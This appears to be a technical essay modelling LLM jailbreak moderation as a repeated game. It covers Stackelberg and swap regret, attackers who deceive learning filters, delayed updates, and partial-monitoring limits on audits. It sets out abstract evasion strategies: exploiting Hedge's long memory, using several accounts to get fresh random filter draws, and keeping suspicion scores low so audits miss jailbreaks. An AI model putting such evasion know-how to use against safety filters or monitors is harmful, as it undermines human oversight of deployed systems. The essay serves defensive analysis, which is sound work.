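Anthropic's filter updates in the summer of 2026 were months apart, while an automated attack can try many variations in minutes. By that measure the company is the leader, and Stackelberg regret is the natural benchmark. Zrnic and colleagues prove a regret bound for a leader who updates slowly and waits for the followers to adapt, assuming the leader's loss after they adapt is convex. The bound is of order √d · T^(3/4), where T is the number of leader updates. Even ignoring √d and the constants, the bound on regret per update falls below 0.1 only after 10,000 updates, which would take more than 800 years at one a month.

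A moderator could try to become the follower by automating something like Peng and colleagues' rapid response. That might work against people who reuse one method for weeks, since most of their attempts would meet the retrained filter. The spammers in Zrnic and colleagues' example care about a week's total clicks, so a filter that catches up within hours removes most of their reward. Retraining would not help against a jailbreaker who needs only one answer, such as detailed help with a weapon, because they keep that answer however quickly the filter changes afterwards.

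### What jailbreakers can see

An attacker must know the filter to best-respond to it, and Podimata notes that people seldom have full knowledge of it. A moderator who draws filters at random can hide the probabilities, the outcome of each draw, or both.

Hiding which filter the moderator has drawn is useful, because a jailbreaker who sees it can send an attack that it misses. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, prove that the best defence in their model needs this kind of randomness. The defence assigns each possible request a probability of detection, draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1, and blocks every request whose probability meets or exceeds it. A request with a detection probability of 0.7 is blocked in 70% of draws.

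In their model, the defender gains nothing by hiding the probabilities. The attacker's gain is the defender's loss, apart from losses from false alarms, which the attacker can't affect, so the defender's best strategy is the one with the best worst case, whether or not attackers can observe it. But repeated attempts weaken the protection. If the filter makes a new random draw for each attempt, a request with a detection probability of 0.7 has a 97% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. A moderator can avoid this by keeping the same draw for each account, but people with several accounts would still get several draws.

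When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, hiding the filter may even make it less accurate. Podimata describes work by Ghalme and colleagues, who call the difference in errors between a hidden classifier and a published one the "price of opacity". This difference can be positive or negative, because publishing a rule makes people's responses easier to predict. In the earlier example, if the sender of request D didn't know where h's boundary lies, they might not make the small change that gets a harmless request through, and h would then wrongly block three quarters of all traffic.

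Secrecy also changes which kind of regret is appropriate. Jailbreakers who can't see the current filter have to infer it from past refusals, so their attacks depend on earlier filters. Stackelberg regret then no longer equals policy regret, and the only rates that might apply are the slower ones for attackers with memory. Podimata also reports a result by Jagadeesan and colleagues that standard algorithms for these games are brittle when people don't respond exactly as the model assumes. Partial knowledge is one likely reason for such departures, and patience is another. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies followers who accept a worse result now to mislead the leader's algorithm.

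### A Stackelberg model of jailbreaking

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) applies the leader-follower model to language models. The game is a single conversation. In each turn, the defender accepts, rejects or redirects a prompt, and the attacker sees the reply before writing the next one. The conversation ends as safe, blocked or jailbroken. A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and the other two outcomes are worth 0 to both.

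The equilibrium is defined by working backwards from the end of the conversation. At each turn, the defender picks the reply that leads to the best final outcome, assuming the attacker will respond optimally from then on. This accounts for the risk that a polite redirection, harmless in itself, makes a later jailbreak possible, which a filter for single messages would miss.

Nobody can compute this equilibrium over all possible prompts, so Han and Zhu define a local version. A conversation is in *local ε-equilibrium* if the current prompt fails and nearby variations of it succeed at an average rate of at most ε. Their defence, the Purple Agent, simulates how an attacker might vary a prompt and blocks the regions where it finds jailbreaks.

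The payoffs don't penalize blocking legitimate requests, so a defender who rejects everything never loses, and that strategy is also an equilibrium. The local condition is also weaker than it sounds, because it limits only the average success of nearby prompts, while an attacker needs just one to succeed. With ε = 0.01, ten out of 1,000 variations could still work.

Han and Zhu's framework defines equilibria, and its stated contributions don't include a regret bound. A local equilibrium describes how safe the defence is around one conversation. It doesn't limit how many jailbreaks the defender will miss while learning, or compare that number with what another filter would have missed. The known regret bounds for Stackelberg games don't apply because Han and Zhu's attacker can write any prompt. Those bounds require a limit on how far attackers can change a request, a suitable cost function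 for changes, or a list of attacker types.

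## Attackers who mislead the learning algorithm

Most Stackelberg regret results assume that attackers are *myopic*, meaning that each one maximizes its utility in the current round and ignores how the moderator will react later. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) makes this assumption and defends it for online platforms and security games, where followers want an immediate result. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) also relies on it.

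The assumption is reasonable for someone who attacks once. But the moderator learns from every attempt, so an attacker who returns many times may accept a worse result now to mislead it.

In an extreme case that economists have long known, a seller makes repeated offers to one buyer, whose valuation is private and never changes. If the buyer is strategic and patient, no policy of adjusting the price earns more than charging the best one-off price in every round, because lowering the price after a refusal gives the buyer a reason to refuse. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this result the No Learning Theorem.

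### Pretending to want something else

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example that fits the previous section's moderator, who checks biology with probability w and cybersecurity otherwise. This time, the moderator loses 1 from a successful attack in either domain. The attacker values success in biology at 3 and in cybersecurity at 1, but the moderator has to learn these values from the attacker's choices.

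An honest attacker expects 3(1 − w) from biology and w from cybersecurity, so they prefer biology until w reaches 3/4. The moderator learns to check biology three quarters of the time. At exactly 3/4 the attacker is indifferent, and by the usual convention they pick the target the moderator prefers, which is biology. The moderator could ensure this by setting w slightly lower.

Now suppose the attacker always behaves as if success in biology were worth only 1. The switch then comes at w = 1/2, and the moderator learns the wrong number:

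| | Honest attacker | Attacker who pretends |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of checking biology | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Moderator's expected loss | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Attacker's true expected gain | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The moderator can't detect the pretence, because an attacker who really valued both domains equally would behave in the same way.

The attacker in this example makes the game look zero-sum. Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in security games the attacker can always do best by leading the defender to a strategy with the best worst-case payoff. The defender could have calculated that strategy without learning anything about the attacker.

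*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows which outcomes a follower can bring about in any finite game. An outcome consists of the leader's probabilities and the follower's response. The follower can induce it with fake payoffs if and only if the leader does at least as well there as under her best worst-case strategy. If she did any worse, she would switch to that strategy. The follower can compute suitable fake payoffs in polynomial time if he knows the leader's own payoffs. His gain from deception can exceed his honest gain by any factor. The leader can lose all the benefit she hoped to get from learning, but she does no worse than if she had played her best worst-case strategy from the start, which in the example limits her loss to 0.5.

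Stackelberg regret, as the previous section defined it, is zero here despite the deception. It compares filters using the responses the attacker would actually have given, and w = 1/2 is the best choice against an attacker who always deceives. Measured against honest responses, the regret is 0.25 per round.

A moderator can sometimes remove the incentive to pretend by announcing how it will use what it learns. Suppose it knows that the attacker values cybersecurity at 1 and biology at either 3 or 1. If the attacker's responses suggest 3, the moderator checks biology with probability 3/4 and cybersecurity with probability 1/4. If they suggest 1, it checks biology with probability 0.5, cybersecurity with probability 0.49, and neither with probability 0.01. An attacker who values biology at 3 but pretends to value it at 1 must then attack cybersecurity, which gains 0.51 per round, while honesty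 gains 0.75. Against an attacker who does value biology at 1, the moderator loses only 0.01 more per round than it would without this precaution.

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) study such menus in general in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*. They prove that even approximating the best menu is NP-hard when there are many attacker types. They also show that deception can be harmless or even beneficial. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to like cooperation reassures the leader, and both do better.

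### Hedge remembers too much

An attacker can also mislead a moderator who never estimates anyone's payoffs and only runs a no-regret algorithm. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, give an example that can be restated with two filters. If the attacker honestly best-responds, the moderator loses 0.7 per round under Filter 1 and 0.8 under Filter 2, while the attacker gains 0.1 under Filter 1 and 1 under Filter 2. The attacker therefore wants the moderator to run Filter 2. Whenever Filter 1 runs, the attacker chooses a response that lowers its own gain to 0.05 but raises the moderator's loss to 0.9. Exp3, a no-regret algorithm, then learns to run Filter 2 because its loss is lower.

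This attacker has to know the moderator's losses. Yu and Chen argue that a follower who sees only their own rewards cannot manipulate the game and does best to respond honestly.

Hedge has a more specific weakness. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls an algorithm *mean-based* if it rarely chooses an option whose past record is clearly worse than another's. In terms of losses, an algorithm is g-mean-based if, whenever one filter's total loss so far exceeds another's by more than gT, it runs the worse filter with probability at most g. The algorithm is mean-based if g tends to zero as T grows.

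Hedge is mean-based because it gives a filter with total loss L a weight of e^(−εL). If Filter 1's total loss exceeds Filter 2's by more than gT, Filter 1's weight is less than e^(−εgT) times Filter 2's, so Hedge runs Filter 1 with probability below e^(−εgT). With three filters, a million rounds and the learning rate that minimises Hedge's bound, ε is about 0.003 and g can be 0.0021. Once a filter's total loss exceeds another's by more than 2,100, Hedge runs it less than 0.21% of the time. Exp3 is also mean-based.

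Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show what an opponent can do with this. Their setting reverses the roles of the previous section, so the jailbreaker is now the leader. The jailbreaker's *Stackelberg value* is the most they could earn per round by openly committing to fixed proportions of attacks and letting the moderator best-respond. Rescaled to losses between 0 and 1, and with a small parameter set to 0.1, Deng and colleagues' game is:

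| Moderator runs | Loss, family 1 | Loss, family 2 | Jailbreaker's gain, family 1 | Jailbreaker's gain, family 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter B | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Filter C | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The jailbreaker gains only when it uses family 2 attacks against Filter C. It can't achieve a net gain by openly committing to a mix of attacks. If more than half of the attacks come from family 2, the moderator runs Filter B. If half or fewer do, the moderator runs either Filter A, which gives the jailbreaker nothing, or Filter C, under which the losses from family 1 at least cancel the gains from family 2. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

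Suppose instead that the jailbreaker sends only family 1 for 500,000 rounds and only family 2 for the next 500,000. A moderator who always runs the filter with the lowest total loss so far does this:

| Rounds | Attacks | Filter | Moderator's loss | Jailbreaker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 500,000 | Family 1 | A | 225,000 | 0 |
| Next 50,000 | Family 2 | A | 50,000 | 0 |
| Last 450,000 | Family 2 | C | 225,000 | 450,000 |

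Filter B stops every attack in the second half, but its losses from the first half keep its total above Filter C's until the very end. Hedge switches more gradually, and the jailbreaker gains about 444,000 against it. Either way, the jailbreaker gains close to 0.45 per round instead of 0.

The moderator loses 500,000 in total and would have lost the same amount using Filter B or Filter C throughout. The standard regret in the table is therefore zero, so it does not reveal the attack.

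### Swap regret

The moderator's mistake shows up if we look only at the rounds in which Filter C ran. All 450,000 attacks came from family 2, and Filter B would have stopped every one. *Swap regret* counts this. Let π be a rule that assigns to each filter a replacement, which may be the same filter. Swap regret is

Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min over π of Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, π(Xₜ)).

With K filters there are K^K such rules. Standard regret considers only the rules that replace every filter with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller. In the table above, swap regret is 225,000, which comes from replacing C with B and leaving A alone.

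Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round, apart from a term that tends to zero, against a moderator with no swap regret. The argument has three steps:

1. Group the rounds by the filter that ran.
2. Because swap regret is small, each filter that ran often is close to the best choice against the mixture of attacks in its own group.
3. A jailbreaker who had openly committed to that mixture would have faced the same filter. The average gain in each group is therefore at most about the Stackelberg value, and so is the average over all groups.

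Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. The moderator keeps a separate copy of Hedge for each filter, and each copy learns mainly from the rounds in which its own filter was likely to run. The moderator sets the probabilities so that picking a filter directly is equivalent to picking a copy with those same probabilities and running the filter it selects. The swap regret is then at most K times the bound for one copy, or about 2,200 for the three filters and a million rounds. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why the trick above fails against this algorithm. A moderator who switches to Filter C starts collecting fresh data for it, so Filter B's old losses no longer hide B's current performance.

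The protection can take many rounds to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which the follower's two options differ by only a small amount, and the leader can earn the follower's regret per round divided by that amount. For ten filters and a million rounds, the bound on swap regret is 0.011 per round. If the difference is 0.01, the bound does not rule out the leader taking the whole prize in every round. Hartline also notes that games with several moves need a stronger condition than no swap regret. A conversation of many turns would be such a game.

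*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is some game in which an opponent beats the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. But low swap regret can also make it easier for an attacker to find a good strategy against a moderator. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a family of games in which an opponent can find its Stackelberg strategy in a polynomial number of rounds against any learner with no swap regret, but needs exponentially many against mean-based learners.

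### How much should a moderator worry?

These theorems limit what the jailbreaker gains, which need not equal what the moderator loses. In the three-filter example, the moderator's average loss is 0.5, the value of the game, so the jailbreaker did well without pushing the moderator's loss above the limit that standard regret guarantees. The jailbreaker's extra gain matters to the moderator only if it represents harm that the moderator's losses leave out.

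The problem does not arise in a zero-sum game, because the value guarantee also caps the opponent's gain. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) adds that an opponent in such a game can do about as well as possible by running any no-regret algorithm, so knowing the moderator's algorithm gives no lasting advantage. The cap also holds in any game where the moderator has only two filters, since having no standard regret then implies having no swap regret.

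Moderation isn't quite zero-sum, because jailbreakers usually gain nothing when a filter blocks a biologist. Even so, a jailbreaker in the running example would gain almost nothing extra by misleading Hedge. Suppose the jailbreaker gains 1 for each miss and ignores legitimate users. Misses can't exceed the moderator's total loss, which Hedge keeps to 0.3 per round plus a shrinking term. The jailbreaker could gain almost 0.3 per round without misleading Hedge, by openly drawing just under 30% of attacks from family 1, because the moderator would respond with Filter 1.

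An opponent also needs information to exploit a learner. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that an opponent who doesn't know the learner's payoffs can't secure even the Stackelberg value against every no-regret algorithm. To secure it, the opponent needs to know more about the learner's payoffs or its algorithm. A moderator therefore has some reason to keep private exactly how it weighs misses against wrongly blocked requests, though jailbreakers could infer part of this weighting from what the filters block.

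### Responding slowly

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a defence for moderators who face a returning attacker. The attacker misleads the learning algorithm to change later filters, so the moderator delays those changes. The defence works only if attackers are impatient.

The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, measures an attacker's patience. A gain t rounds from now is worth γᵗ times as much as the same gain now. γ can also describe turnover, where each attacker leaves with probability 1 − γ after every round and a newcomer from the same population replaces them. An attacker then stays for 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average.

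In the example with two domains, take γ = 0.9 per day and suppose the moderator currently checks biology 70% of the time. An honest attacker chooses biology and expects 0.9. Pretending means choosing cybersecurity, which gives 0.7, a loss of 0.2 today. Suppose one such choice misleads the moderator into using w = 1/2 from then on, which raises the attacker's gain by 0.75 a day. The extra gain is worth 6.75 today if the moderator reacts tomorrow, but only 0.005 if the moderator reacts after 70 days. Pretending is therefore worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, where the extra gain is smaller than the 0.2 loss.

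In general, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything from D rounds ahead onwards is worth at most γ^D / (1 − γ) today. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore set the delay to

D = T_γ ln(T_γ / ε), where T_γ = 1/(1 − γ),

rounded up. A rational attacker will then never give up more than ε in the current round. With ε = 0.01 and one round per day, the delays are:

| Discount factor per day | Average stay | Delay |
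|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 days | 11 days |
| 0.9 | 10 days | 70 days |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 922 days |

The moderator must also allow for attackers who choose a response that is only nearly best. At w = 3/4, an attacker willing to lose 0.01 might choose cybersecurity, and the moderator's loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.75. Setting w to 0.747 makes biology better for the attacker by 0.012, which is more than the 0.01 they would give up, and the moderator loses 0.253. The learning algorithm needs a similar margin because it can't trust responses from attackers who are almost indifferent.

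The simplest way to add a delay is to run D copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, which can multiply the regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues do better in several games by working in batches. For security games with n targets, their regret is of order n(log T + T_γ), leaving out further logarithmic factors, so attackers' patience adds a fixed amount to the regret instead of multiplying it. For classifiers whose attackers lose utility with every change they make, the regret is of order T_γ^(1/4) √d T^(3/4). If attackers stay for 100 rounds on average, this bound is roughly three times the one for myopic attackers. These bounds require the moderator to know γ, although the security-game method has a version that doesn't, with a larger bound.

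As γ approaches 1, the delay grows without limit. Albert and colleagues are more hopeful about followers who are as patient as the leader. They prove that in randomly generated games, the probability that a leader can benefit from learning tends to 1 as the number of follower types grows, so the pricing problem is an exception. But their leader commits to a complete policy in advance and knows how likely each type is, whereas a moderator has no list of probabilities for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

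### Delay against patching

A 70-day delay is the opposite of Peng and colleagues' rapid response, which retrains a filter after a few examples. If a new jailbreak succeeds 1,000 times a day, a filter that waits 70 days to retrain will miss 70,000 attacks. Few companies would accept that to discourage an attacker who may not exist.

As a compromise, a moderator could patch confirmed jailbreaks immediately and delay only the decisions that depend on guesses about what attackers want, such as how to divide checks between domains or whether to loosen a filter after a quiet month. Attackers can easily pretend to care less about biology than they do, but a jailbreak that produced prohibited output works whatever their motives were. Haghtalab and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this compromise, because the theorem requires every choice of filter to ignore the latest responses. Fast patches can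 also reward an attacker who wants to cause disruption. Someone who wanted to inconvenience Anthropic's customers, for example, might have welcomed the stricter cybersecurity filter of summer 2026.

### A crowd or one patient agent?

The models in this section have a single attacker, who gives up some reward by pretending and later receives the whole benefit. In an anonymous crowd, each person who pretends bears the full loss but shares the benefit with everyone else. The attacker in the earlier example gives up 0.2 today for a future gain of 6.75. If that attacker were one of a thousand and had a thousandth of the influence on the moderator, the gain would shrink to less than 0.007. Each person would therefore do better to attack honestly, even if the crowd as a whole would gain from deception.

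Most jailbreakers who act alone are therefore probably close to myopic, and have little reason to mislead the algorithm in the way a long delay would prevent. The exceptions are groups that can share costs and wait, such as a criminal organisation or a government agency, and individuals who control enough accounts to produce much of the attack traffic. Someone who needs only one answer could also be patient if that answer is valuable enough. Total traffic may not reveal such an attacker, so a moderator can't safely estimate γ from how long the average user stays.

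A crowd of attackers can still exploit Hedge's long memory without planning to. If one family of attacks is popular for six months and another for the next six, the losses follow the same path as in the three-filter example, and Hedge runs Filter C for months when Filter B would have stopped every attack. Low swap regret limits that mistake whether or not attackers planned the change.

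## When missed jailbreaks go unseen

Hedge and Exp3 both require at least the live filter's loss, but a moderator often doesn't know it. A reviewer can read a blocked request and decide whether it was harmful. But a jailbreaker who gets past the filter usually has no reason to report it, so the moderator may never learn of the miss. The moderator then has less than bandit feedback, because even the live filter's loss is unknown.

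Counting blocked attacks doesn't show how many were missed. If the count halves in a month, jailbreakers may have given up or found a way past the filter.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the moderator has to allow or block each of T similar borderline requests, and each mistake adds 1 to its loss. Nobody ever checks whether a request was harmful, even if the moderator blocked it. We can compare two cases, one in which all the requests are harmful and one in which all are harmless.

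1. The moderator sees exactly the same things in both worlds, so in round t it blocks with the same probability qₜ in both.
2. Its expected loss in that round is 1 − qₜ in the harmful world and qₜ in the harmless one.
3. These two losses add up to 1 in every round and to T over the whole game. In at least one of the worlds, the moderator therefore expects to lose at least T/2.
4. Always blocking would have lost nothing in the harmful world, and always allowing would have lost nothing in the harmless one. The regret is therefore at least T/2 in one of them.

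Over a million requests, that is 500,000. If the loss from a wrong block is only 0.01, the moderator does best by blocking about 99% of the time, but its regret in the worse world is still about 9,900 and grows in proportion to T.

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) proves this for any finite game with two outcomes in which no option is always best and none reveals the outcome. The jailbreaker doesn't have to adapt or be clever, because each world is a fixed list of requests.

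### Apple tasting

A moderator who reviews blocked requests is in a better position, because blocking a request reveals whether it was a jailbreak. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) introduced a model of this situation in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. Antos and colleagues explain it with an orchard that sells apples, some of them rotten. The orchard finds out whether an apple is rotten only if it tastes the apple, and it can't sell an apple it has tasted.

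| Decision | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless | What the moderator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow (sell the apple) | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Block and review (taste it) | 0 | 1 | Whether the request was harmful |

Suppose that a learner who always saw the truth would wrongly block at most M₊ requests and miss at most M₋ jailbreaks. According to Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, Helmbold and colleagues showed how to turn it into an apple-tasting learner that expects to make at most

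M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

mistakes. One way to get this bound is to block and review a random fraction p of the requests that the original learner would allow. This adds at most pT wrong blocks. Each mistake that the learner would have corrected after one miss now takes an average of 1/p attempts to catch, so there are at most M₋/p misses. The sum of the two is smallest at p = √(M₋/T).

With a million requests, M₊ = 100 and M₋ = 10, the original learner makes at most 110 mistakes. The apple-tasting learner randomly blocks about 0.3% of requests that appear harmless, and its mistake bound is 6,425.

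Unseen misses add the most mistakes when harmful requests are rare. Raman and colleagues give an example that fits moderation well. Suppose exactly one kind of request is harmful, out of a list too long to check item by item. A moderator who sees its misses can allow everything until the first miss, then block that kind, making only one mistake. A moderator who doesn't see its misses has to keep testing, and its mistakes grow like √T. But if every kind is harmful except one, even this second moderator makes only one mistake, because it can block everything until it blocks the harmless kind, then allow that kind.

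These examples assume that some filter in the set is always right. Without that assumption, Raman and colleagues prove that the best possible regret is between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T), where L is the Littlestone dimension of the set of filters. For the earlier grid of 1,001 thresholds, L is 9, so the best possible regret over a million requests is between about 1,060 and 33,500. Hedge's bound with full information was 1,859.

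### Partial monitoring

*Partial monitoring* generalises apple tasting to any finite sets of options, outcomes and feedback. One table lists the loss for each option and outcome, and another lists the feedback the learner receives. The learner is given both tables but may not observe its loss.

In *Partial monitoring*, Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013) classify these games by how the learner can find out which of two options is better. The important pairs are *neighbours*, where a small change in how often each outcome occurs can switch the best choice from one to the other.

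- If feedback from two neighbours is always enough to compare them, the game is *locally observable*, and the best possible regret is of order √T.
- If some comparison needs feedback from a third, worse option, but every comparison is possible, the game is only *globally observable*, and the rate is T^(2/3).
- If some comparison is impossible, regret is linear in T.

Regret can also be zero if one option is best whatever happens. No other rates are possible. Bartók and colleagues' theorem didn't cover some special cases against adversarial opponents, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) finds the same split between √T, T^(2/3) and T in games with linear losses.

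The T^(2/3) rate arises because the learner must incur loss to get information. The tradeoff is the same as in the lower bound for switching costs, except that the learner incurs loss for each label, which reveals the truth about one request, instead of for each switch.

### Where moderation fits

If the company doesn't audit allowed traffic, how fast regret grows depends on whether it reviews blocked requests. If it reviews none, the two-worlds argument applies and regret is linear in T. If it reviews every one, the game is apple tasting and regret grows as √T.

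The same is true when the moderator chooses between whole filters. Suppose that, out of a million requests, Filter 1 blocks 1,000 that Filter 2 would allow, and Filter 2 blocks a different 1,000 that Filter 1 would allow. The moderator can estimate how many jailbreaks are in each group by running each filter some of the time and reviewing its blocks. If there are 30 in the first and 10 in the second, Filter 1 is better. The moderator can have low regret without knowing whether a hundred or ten thousand jailbreaks get past both filters, because those jailbreaks add the same amount to both losses.

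Random audits add a third option, which is to allow a request and have someone read the exchange afterwards. An audit adds to the loss from allowing a request, because it takes a reviewer's time and doesn't stop the jailbreak. If audits are the only source of labels, regret grows as T^(2/3). Antos and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that can ask the user for the correct label but incurs a loss each time it asks. If the company already reviews its blocks, audits don't improve the √T rate, but they let the company check apparently harmless requests without turning users away.

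Reports from outside take less work to get, but the moderator doesn't know what share of jailbreaks people report. Ten reports in a month could mean 100 misses with 10% reported, or 1,000 misses with 1% reported. If a stricter filter would prevent every miss but add 500 to the loss through wrong blocks, it is worthwhile only in the second case. The moderator can't tell the two cases apart from reports alone, so regret again grows linearly. To tell them apart, the moderator would have to audit traffic, or try the stricter filter and review what it blocks. A report can still make an audit much more productive, because reviewers can search stored traffic for the method it describes.

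| Source of labels | Best possible rate |
|---|---|
| None | T |
| Reviews of every blocked request | √T |
| Only reviews that cost extra | T^(2/3) |
| Only outside reports, at an unknown rate | T |

Antos et al. and Bartók et al. both assume that adversarial opponents are oblivious. Jailbreakers who react to the filter can make matters worse. For example, as soon as the stricter filter's trial begins, they may abandon the attacks it stops, so reviewers find few of those attacks among the blocked requests.

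### What a 1% audit finds

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests, and 100 of them, or one in 100,000, are successful jailbreaks. If reviewers read a random 1% of the exchanges, or 100,000, they find one jailbreak on average.

To estimate the total, the moderator multiplies the number found by 100. In general, if reviewers read each exchange with probability p, each jailbreak they find counts as 1/p. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. With J jailbreaks, its variance is J(1/p − 1), which here is 100 × 99 = 9,900. The standard deviation is therefore about 99.5, almost as large as the true total of 100.

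| Share audited | Exchanges read | Jailbreaks found, on average | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 316 | 90% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 | 99.5 | 37% |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 10 | 30 | 0.003% |
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 50 | 10 | Practically zero |

Finding no jailbreaks in a random 1% of traffic is weak evidence of safety. Even if the traffic contained 298 jailbreaks, the audit would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

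Comparing filters this way is slow. Suppose a new filter would reduce misses from 100 to 50 per 10 million requests. If the moderator audits 1% of 10 million requests under each filter, there is a 53% chance that reviewers find at least as many jailbreaks under the new filter as under the old one. Each filter would have to handle about 240 million requests for the expected difference in jailbreaks found to be twice its standard deviation. At a million requests a day, testing both filters would take about 16 months.

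The noise also weakens regret bounds. If the best of ten filters loses 100 in total and the moderator sees every label, Hedge's small-loss bound on regret is about 24. With a 1% audit, the best filter's losses in the audited sample total only about 1, and the bound on regret within the sample is 4.4. Each audited loss represents 100 actual losses, so the bound on actual regret is about 445, more than four times the best filter's total loss.

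All of this assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly flag one harmless exchange in 1,000, they will flag about 100 in the sample, along with the one real jailbreak.

Reviewers could concentrate on suspicious exchanges instead. Suppose the 1% of exchanges with the highest scores contain 80 of the 100 jailbreaks. If reviewers read half of that group and spend the other half of their time on a random sample of the rest, they find about 40 jailbreaks, and the standard deviation of their estimate falls to 63. But if jailbreakers learn to keep their scores low enough that all 100 jailbreaks fall outside the top 1%, the standard deviation rises to 140, which is higher than with a purely random audit.

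When exchanges are already stored, reviewers benefit from choosing which to read next. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner receives n items at the start and picks their order. In an audit, reading a harmless exchange would count as one mistake, and so would leaving a jailbreak unread. Regret is then of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, even for score thresholds that can take any value. An adversary who controlled the order could prevent this by halving the range of possible thresholds. If some threshold perfectly separates harmful from harmless exchanges, reviewers can start at the highest score and stop at the first harmless exchange, having made one mistake. However, such an audit only finds jailbreaks that have already succeeded.

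### Applicants who want to be tasted

*Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies one-sided feedback when people adapt to the decision rule. Its main examples are lending and hiring. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and applicants alter their applications to get one. The bank announces a linear rule, and each applicant can move their features by a distance of at most δ. The bank knows δ. Applicants make the smallest change that gets them accepted. The bank's reward from a loan is a linear function of the applicant's original features, plus random noise.

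The algorithm raises the acceptance threshold enough to offset the largest possible change in an applicant's features. An applicant who clears the raised threshold with room to spare had no reason to change anything, so the bank knows their features are genuine. The algorithm learns only from these applicants.

Harris and colleagues measure *strategic regret*, which compares the bank with the best rule it could have used had everyone been honest. This is at least as high as Stackelberg regret. If applicants are independent draws from a sufficiently varied population, the bound is of order

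min{ d^(5/2) √T / (1 − δ)^(d/2), d·T^(2/3) },

where d is the number of features, leaving out logarithmic factors. The second term comes from accepting everyone for a while, which gives nobody a reason to pretend, and then fixing a rule. With ten features, δ = 0.5 and a million applicants, the first term is about 10 million and the second is 100,000, ignoring constants. The √T term becomes the smaller one only after about 10¹⁸ applicants.

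If an adversary chooses the applicants, the regret rate for d features and T rounds is T^((d+1)/(d+2)), or about 316,000 for ten features and a million rounds. The algorithm also has to keep a weight for every rule on a grid whose size grows exponentially with d.

The regret bounds don't cover moderation, which reverses an important part of this model. Loan applicants want to be accepted, which reveals the truth about them, while jailbreakers want to get through the filter, which hides it. The bank can collect honest data by accepting everyone, but a moderator who did the same would learn nothing without audits. Blocking everyone and reviewing the requests would reveal the labels but shut down the service. In the model, people who can't get through don't change their requests, so the blocked requests would be genuine. Real jailbreakers often keep sending altered versions after a refusal.

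### Paying for labels with SCOUT

A moderator can also use extra resources to find out whether a request is a jailbreak before it decides. Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, study a similar choice in an epidemic, where patients arrive at a hospital one at a time and the hospital either tests each patient or predicts from symptoms whether they are ill. For a moderator, a test could mean asking a person to review the request before the model answers, which the next section discusses.

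The SCOUT algorithm must satisfy *(α, δ)-safety*, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong decisions so far never exceeds α during the T rounds. Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, and a tested patient never counts as an error. If α = 1% and δ = 5%, there must be at least a 95% chance that the running error rate never goes above 1%.

SCOUT works as follows:

1. It estimates how symptoms predict illness, using the test results of even-numbered patients.
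2. It estimates how common each combination of symptoms is, using odd-numbered patients, tested or not.
3. From these it calculates how uncertain a prediction must be to justify a test, and adds a margin for errors in its estimates.
4. It tests patients whose predictions are more uncertain than that, and relies on its prediction for the others.

Regret here means the number of extra tests compared with a threshold rule that knows both the true model and the distribution of patients. Baharav and colleagues prove that it is at most

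T₀ + C(M/m)√(dT ln(T/δ) / (p\*λ₀)),

where T₀ and C are constants, d is the number of features, and p\* is the share of patients that the informed rule tests. M and m are the highest and lowest densities of patients over the possible combinations of features, and λ₀ measures how varied the tested patients are. The extra tests per patient therefore tend to zero. In simulations with two and eight features, SCOUT's error rate started well below α and rose towards it without going over.

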